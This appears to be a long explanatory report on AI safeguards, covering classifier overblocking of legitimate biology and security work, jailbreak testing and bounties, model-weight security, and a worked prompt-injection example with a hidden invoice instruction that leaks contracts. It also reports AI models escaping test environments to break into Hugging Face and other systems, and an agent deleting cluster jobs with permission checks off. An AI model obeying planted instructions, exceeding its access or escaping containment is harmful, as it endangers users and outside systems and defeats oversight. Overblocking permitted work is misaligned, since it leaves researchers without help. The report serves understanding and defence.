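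Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, with exceptions for flagged conversations and legal duties. These precautions are sensible, but they don't make the flags more accurate. If only 1% of flags are right, 99 of every 100 conversations the reviewers open belong to innocent people.

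Banks, hospitals and law firms have their own rules about who may see their records, and many customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that storage was hard for them to accept. Some independent testers also refused to send Fable 5 their private test questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which automated checks run across related conversations that OpenAI staff cannot read. The conversations stay on the customer's systems or are stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and uses this to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the conversation. The exception is images flagged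 as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for human review because the law requires it to report them.

Anthropic changed course two weeks later, after pushback from businesses, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Under the new system, customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans them for patterns, and the customer's staff investigate what it finds. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn, and in the meantime let eligible customers use Fable without storing conversations. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the long-term monitoring it had called necessary in June, though classifiers could still check individual requests.

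Both designs protect confidential records much better than storing them with the developer does. They suit a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief using an employee's password. Anthropic's version would be of little use if the attacker were the customer, because the customer would be investigating its own misuse. That risk is probably reasonable with a large bank, but not with an unknown company that has just opened an account.

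### Harmless requests that get blocked

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the new classifiers were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes every session with a flag, right or wrong. Some people have read it as the rate of mistakes, including a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief, who called it "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and said that legitimate requests set off the classifiers far more often than that in testing. Because a session may contain many requests, the figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the 2026 paper, which is measured per request and covers only weapons.

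An average also doesn't show how badly the most affected users fare. If one session in thirty involved security work, and the classifiers interrupted only those sessions but all of them, the average interruption rate would be just over 3%. Security researchers would find the model unusable even though most users would have no complaints.

Researchers complained soon after the launch. Matt Suiche, who works at the security startup Tolmo, told TechCrunch that asking for "secure code" was enough to get a weaker model, and that the safeguard seemed to react to keywords (The Context, 2026). The practitioner in SecurityBrief had the same trouble with "CVEs", the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the classifiers treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under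 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* repeated the complaint. These anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurs.

Suiche's guess about keywords is plausible even though the classifiers are language models and not word lists. A classifier can learn to treat a word as a sign of harm if the word appears mostly in the harmful examples. When Google launched Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, it found that comments mentioning certain identity groups got higher scores, which can happen because words like "gay" and "Muslim" often appear in abusive comments.

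Anthropic's own rules support part of the complaint. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list that divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk work that professionals also do, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Anthropic blocks this too until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.
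- Lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic means to allow much of this, but admits that it blocks "a large fraction".
- Harmless work, which includes secure coding, debugging and repairing known flaws. The classifiers should let this through.

By this standard, blocking a request for secure code is a mistake, but blocking a professional who wants to test a client's defences is deliberate. The list also excludes ordinary fraud from these classifiers, so they would not stop a scam text from a fake bank, although other safeguards might.

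Many of the mistakes result from the choice of threshold. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it is more certain to catch the dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to the same post. With the margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier often reaches only harmless material. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

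Biologists were affected most, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that helpful and harmful research can look identical. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. The company said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch for everyone by weeks or months.

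By then Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. The company checked that the new classifier still "generally" caught dangerous research, though "generally" is vaguer than a measured rate of misses. But the size of the reduction shows how much harmless biology the first version had flagged.

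OpenAI faces the same problem and warned before releasing Astra that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for computer misuse, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Better classifiers can help a doctor who wants a lab result explained, because her request differs from a dangerous one, but they can do much less for a virologist whose request is identical to an attacker's. Anthropic said in August that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that it would give verified researchers separate access.

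## How are safeguards tested, and how long do they hold?

A safeguard that blocks vaccine researchers is justified only if it also stops attackers. To check whether it does, companies have skilled testers attack the product before release. The companies record how long the testers take to succeed and how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

### From a rule to a test

Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), a developer first turns its own rules for users into requirements for its safeguards. If the rules forbid cyberattacks with the model, for example, the safeguards must prevent them. The developer should also say which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, since a safeguard that stops an amateur may be useless against an intelligence service. It then lists the safeguards it will rely on and gathers evidence that they meet the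 requirements, preferably with outsiders collecting or checking the evidence.

Testers need a set of forbidden tasks, which is hard to write because users can leave out a harmful purpose. Someone who wants a gun to shoot a crowd can just ask how to get a gun. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a research non-profit, prepared 180 requests for technical details that have few legitimate uses however the request is worded. Two outside experts rated each request. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where industry uses many of the same procedures. The team also added 180 simpler requests with an obviously harmful purpose.

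Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Four private organisations also attacked the model for over a month, and the UK institute tested it in several rounds. Unlike real attackers, these outside testers could read the reasoning of the model that checks answers and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. This access makes the test harsher than a real attack, but it also helps testers find more weaknesses in the time they have.

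Grading takes some care because a model can agree to a request and then produce nothing useful. Timm and colleagues used automated graders to check whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. The graders matched human labels on 89% of a 600-answer sample. They counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the team's count of successful attacks is probably too low. Nobody checked whether the technical details were correct.

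OpenAI measured usefulness more directly by giving a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, a set of computer security tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak found by the automated search, and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike those that worked on Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which made the model much less capable.

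With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the same jailbreak. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and repeated the test, and the figure fell to 0%. The repair worked against that attack, but others may still work, and people will invent new ones after release, so the institute recommends that developers keep reassessing their safeguards.

### Paying for reports after release

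Companies can also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an updated version of its classifiers. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 in July and made the scheme an ongoing private programme. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have said such schemes could help the way reporting flaws helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

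AI companies' bounty programmes set much stricter conditions than many security researchers are used to. For its main programme, Anthropic requires participants to apply and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object that such agreements cover even flaws the company has already repaired. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The companies grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and a company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to grade them low.

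Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone may report to it without signing an agreement and may publish after settling the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

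Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he stands to benefit from more outside testing. I would not discount the criticism much for that, because the terms he and Barton-Cooper quote come from the companies' own documents.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they take long-term work to fix. That may be true of the underlying weakness, but OpenAI says it had dealt with everything the four private organisations found by the time GPT-5.6 launched, about five weeks after they started testing.

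Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to take reports of flaws, pass them to every affected company under a time-limited embargo, and later publish how long the repairs took. A coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for ordinary software since 1988. The new body would need an agreed scale of severity, and Anthropic said in 2026 that none existed. The company has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), the scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could weaponize it, and how easy it is to discover.

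### Why expert hours say more than a pass rate

The easiest test is to run a stored list of known jailbreaks and count how many the product blocks. This helps developers notice when a new version is worse than the last. But it is a poor predictor of what an attacker can do, because the developer has usually trained against the same attacks or similar ones, and an attacker can try others.

Attackers also need only one success. If a product blocks 99% of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a good attacker learns from each refusal, which makes the pass rate even more misleading.

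The UK institute therefore records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, including the time they spend adapting their attacks, which testing with a fixed list leaves out. This is a "pretty rough metric", as Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. The result depends on who is attacking, what tools they have and how much of the system they can see. The testers also get better with practice, so a safeguard that lasts as long as last year's did is probably stronger.

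A jailbreak that took a week to develop takes minutes to copy once somebody has posted it online. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program searches for jailbreaks, the cost of running it may be a better measure of a safeguard's strength than the hours spent by the person who started it.

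### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In each case, the answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time testers needed varied widely. In two tests on biological misuse, six months apart, they broke the first system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the second. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That reading is generous, because the institute compared two unnamed "leading systems" and did not say that the same company made both. Some of the difference may therefore be between companies rather than the result of progress over time.

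The time needed to jailbreak a model varies widely between companies. Davies said that his team needed about 30 minutes for one company's recent model and about five hours for another's. The time varies even more with the subject of the request. For one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This explains why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while people post embarrassing answers from its model on social media.

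The gap exists partly because companies have built separate classifiers for biology and left other subjects to refusal training. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to defend without annoying ordinary users. Even within a defended subject, its testers found that the model answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

The institute found almost no relationship between models' capability, measured by a hard science test, and how well they resisted attackers in a public competition (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the progress mostly to the effort companies put into defences.

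The 2026 results for GPT-5.6 follow the same pattern. In every round of testing up to the launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, though with the extra access described above. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with no apparent loss of the model's ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI does not give the institute's results for biology, but OpenAI's own figures suggest that biology is still better defended than cybersecurity. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

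### The same attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI names the systems it tests, whereas the institute doesn't name most of those it ranks. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 prepared attacks on flagship models from four companies. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500 combinations by hand.

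The researchers tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, on all 72 requests in the subject. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. The last column of the table gives an estimate of what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

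| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for grading errors to explain. The $14,000 figure is less certain because it is a statistical lower bound, and nobody has found a jailbreak at that price. Even if 1,000 random attempts produce no jailbreaks, the true success rate could still be about three in a thousand.

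Experience mattered a lot against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks, even though the expert had not tailored them to any model.

Of the five subjects tested, Grok 4.5 did better than the earlier Grok 4.3 only in biology. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to suggest that $58 buys harmful answers from Grok 4.5 in all five subjects. The estimate for cybersecurity alone was $24.

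Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies because these cost too much to run on this scale. They warn that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 prepared attacks in the week of 13 July, days after OpenAI reported that the UK institute had broken it in every round. OpenAI's repairs may account for some of the difference, but I think most of it comes from the kind of test. FAR.AI tested whether a model resists attacks already in circulation, while the institute tested whether experts who keep trying can find a new one.

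### Is seven hours a long time?

People draw different conclusions from these results. Davies thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" when the adversary is dedicated, and expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the safeguards are not robust. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It also hypothesises that repeated refusals and bans would hinder someone trying to make a biological weapon, because the process takes many steps.

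How much safeguards slow an attacker depends largely on whether one jailbreak can be reused. An intrusion into a company's network may take hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would spend a great deal of time and risk losing the account with every failure. With a universal jailbreak, most of that work is over after the first success. Some of the institute's cybersecurity jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were universal, which is a serious problem for OpenAI's argument in that area.

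The pessimistic view applies to a state intelligence service or an organised criminal group, for which seven hours is a day's work for one employee and the result can be used until the company notices. It also applies to an unskilled person who gets a working jailbreak from somebody else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so attackers don't have to discover everything themselves.

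The view that people are deterred when safeguards become harder to break fits someone who acts alone, has no special skill and can't get a ready-made jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a comparable attack. But this person can also try another company's model, and a strong safeguard on Fable 5 doesn't make Grok any harder to break. We therefore can't tell from tests of a single product whether harm in the world falls.

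The institute takes a position between the two. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, and some of those models will have weak safeguards or none. But it argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". It is hard to say how much time. The UK AI Security Institute has sketched how a developer could combine tests of its separate safeguards to estimate how much they slow attackers down. The estimate would draw partly on hours of expert testing, but the developer would also have to guess how many people will try, how skilled they are, and how many will open a new account after a ban.

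## How are model weights and company systems protected?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own servers, avoiding the classifiers, account bans and log reviews on the company's servers. The stolen model still has its refusal training, but a short round of retraining can remove it, so the thief doesn't need a jailbreak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

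### Who would steal a model?

Stealing a model is attractive because training one costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It also reports that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked by then. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

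Possible thieves of model weights include amateur hackers, criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and intelligence services. RAND lists 38 ways they could get at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of these against real systems. Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so a company that guards its main servers well can still lose the model if someone leaves a copy on a less secure machine.

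### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts and defined five security levels, now the usual scale for discussing the security of model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should withstand and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
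| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected processors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

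SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. From SL3 upwards, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of an unreported flaw. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

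The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the two lowest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The measures for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

### What companies say about their own level

Anthropic has been the most specific about its security. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, known as ASL-3, which are described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own risk report, ASL-3 should protect the weights against criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no leading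 developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers.

The similar names of RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are misleading, because SL3 includes insiders. Anthropic's standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but the company doesn't promise to reach that level alone. It argues that if one developer paused development to strengthen its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a reasonable objection to pausing, but a much weaker excuse for poor security, because better protection makes a company's own model harder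 to steal whatever its competitors do.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security level 2+" for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks. This level is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The framework recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. Google may accept less security than recommended if it matches what other companies give similar models. The framework adopts RAND's goals but not its detailed lists of measures, so two companies could both claim level 3 while using quite different protections.

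OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes many security measures but doesn't place them on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker noted that nobody had stated this publicly. Outsiders can check very little about the companies' security. When researchers compared companies' White House pledges with public evidence, the companies scored low on weight security.

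### Access, insiders and outgoing data

The simplest way to protect model weights is to give fewer people access to them. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Restricting access is less disruptive when software lets researchers run experiments on the model and receive the results without being able to copy the weights.

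*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten security controls. One requires two people to approve access to the weights, so a thief can't get in by bribing one employee or stealing one password. Another requires staff with powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Six of the ten controls have caveats that Anthropic redacted, and outsiders can't tell which six.

For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five tiers, with basic checks for the lowest and interviews with references for the highest. Nobody would work alone in the most sensitive areas. They aren't sure that a private company can vet staff well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and think governments may have to help.

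Vetting can't catch someone who turns against the company later, so developers also watch what staff do. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

A company can also limit how fast data leaves its systems, which slows theft because the weights may fill several terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would work and how much they would hamper legitimate use. Under the draft SL5 standard, any transfer too large for the limit would travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

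These limits do little to protect smaller secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a brief conversation. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic considers such an attack successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts that really improve the rival model at risky tasks. It therefore gives customers shortened paraphrases of some of the model's reasoning. In its tests, this clearly reduced how much another model improved at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The company calls the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

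### Chips, suppliers and training data

Encrypting stored weights protects them only until the model runs, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to do its calculations. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor, which even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next step, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

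In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in hardware security. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs don't defend against physical tampering. Chipmakers need years to add the missing protections, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to ask now.

Suppliers can undo much of this work. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended this access within 90 minutes of finding out, and the contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data.

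Anthropic's other supplier problem lasted much longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with this access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it couldn't search those it hadn't kept.

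Attackers can also tamper with a model through its training data. According to Google, they can alter the dataset itself or plant false text on websites before the developer collects it. Google advises developers to record each dataset's source and every change they make to it. These records don't help a company detect tampering, but they help it find the affected models afterward.

The SL5 draft would require all outside data to be kept in isolation until both software and people had checked it. Checking hundreds of millions of documents this way would be very hard, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker.

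### Prompt injection

Attackers can also plant text for a finished model to read. In a prompt injection, the model treats such text as an instruction, as in the earlier example of the job applicant's CV. This is more dangerous when the model can take actions. For example, an office assistant might be able to read its owner's email, search her files and send messages. A stranger emails her an invoice containing a hidden instruction to forward her latest contracts. When she asks for a summary of the invoice, the assistant reads the instruction and sends the contracts. The file server doesn't block this, because the assistant is using her access rights.

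No known training method reliably stops a model from following an instruction hidden in a document, so designers try to limit the damage. Under the principle of least privilege, the assistant gets only the access it needs for the task. If it can read one folder of invoices and can't send email, the hidden instruction can spoil its summary but can't make it leak contracts stored elsewhere. Restricting access also limits what the assistant can do, and people want assistants that can do many things.

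Designers can also try to separate instructions from data. The weaker method is to label outside text as data and train the model not to obey it, which helps, but the model may still obey it. A stronger method divides the work between two models. One receives only the owner's request and plans the steps. The other reads the invoice, has no tools, and may return only an amount and a date. The hidden line could make the amount wrong, but it couldn't add a step to the plan. This design works badly when the owner wants the assistant to follow instructions in a message, such as "do whatever my accountant asks in this email".

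The last defence is to ask a person for approval before the assistant sends or deletes anything or makes a payment. This works if the person reads each request, but someone who approves fifty harmless actions a day will probably stop reading them. People also turn the checks off. At Anthropic, old instructions caused an employee's agent to start other agents with their permission checks disabled, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. No attacker was involved, but there would have been no permission check to stop a prompt injection either. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident.

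Even a low success rate can leave a serious risk. If a well-defended assistant obeyed one hidden instruction in a hundred, an attacker who sent the invoice to 1,000 companies could expect about ten sets of contracts. Anthropic is more hopeful, arguing that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could use them for free computing, yet nobody is known to have done so on a large scale. This is some evidence against mass hijacking, but little evidence about the risk from a patient attacker who wants one company's files and needs to succeed only once.

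### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models running in an internal test with reduced safeguards left their intended environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. A monitoring tool had warned OpenAI of suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

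OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now requires stronger isolation wherever a system runs code written by a model, and has put more barriers between risky work and the internet, so that one failure shouldn't let a model out. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access. In mid-August, many jobs still had to be moved to the new environments.

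OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but it now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Small detectors check every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, they are now expected to pause the work, which is the change most relevant to what happened in June.

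On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents to a mistake in setting up an outside supplier's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues regard a model that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider. Many defences against foreign spies would help contain such a model, but the group's draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for this threat.

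## How does a company decide when to release a model, and to whom?

After training a model, a developer can keep it inside the company, share it with a few partners, sell access to the public or publish the weights. The largest developers base this decision partly on their safety frameworks and partly on judgement. Companies have held models back for reasons their frameworks don't cover.

### From a threshold to a decision

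A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make serious harm much more likely. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

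The company then has to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. No test directly measures whether a model would "significantly help", so staff have to combine test scores, experiments and expert opinion. Anthropic doesn't specify in its policy which tests would settle this, because it thinks it is too early to say. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. This is flexible, but Anthropic admits that two developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

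Reaching a threshold triggers safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, keep looking for jailbreaks, and control which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers. For the higher one, it would extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of request. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it stopped promising to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

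At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust must also approve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

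In both companies, the executives who decide on releases are also responsible for revenue. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk report if the trust asks for one, or if a model has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it had met this threshold, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

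### Hacking ability in three frameworks

The frameworks differ most clearly on cyberattacks, the risk behind most of the restricted releases in 2026.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None in its table of thresholds | Nothing automatic |
| OpenAI | "Critical": without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
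| Google | The model could substantially help with cyberattacks | Recommended protection of the weights at "Security level 2+" |

OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", concerns the risks of releasing a model. The rule for the higher threshold, "Critical", applies even to models the company doesn't plan to release. This makes sense for hacking, because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage during a test.

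The gap in Anthropic's table is surprising, because the company has restricted models over their hacking ability and runs classifiers to block cyberattacks. It evidently can act without a threshold. But if it released a strong hacking model without restrictions, critics could not cite a threshold in the table that it had violated. OpenAI's definition gives critics more to cite, although people can still disagree about how many systems are "many". Google's threshold is lower and should therefore apply to models earlier, but the security level in the table protects against theft and doesn't determine who may use the model.

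### Five degrees of openness

The most cautious option is to use the model only inside the company. Staff can test it and have it search the company's own software for flaws, and no customer can misuse it. But outsiders get none of the benefit and may not know what the model can do. A private model can also still cause harm, and employees often work with fewer safeguards than customers do. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. A developer can also use a private model to build the next one faster. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

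A developer can also release a model only to a few partners, such as a browser maker, a bank and a security firm. It can keep in close touch with them and watch how they use the model, while they fix their software before attackers get something similar. One drawback is that the developer decides who gets protected first, and it will probably think of large companies with good security teams before a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies depend on. Another is that every partner has employees and suppliers who might leak access.

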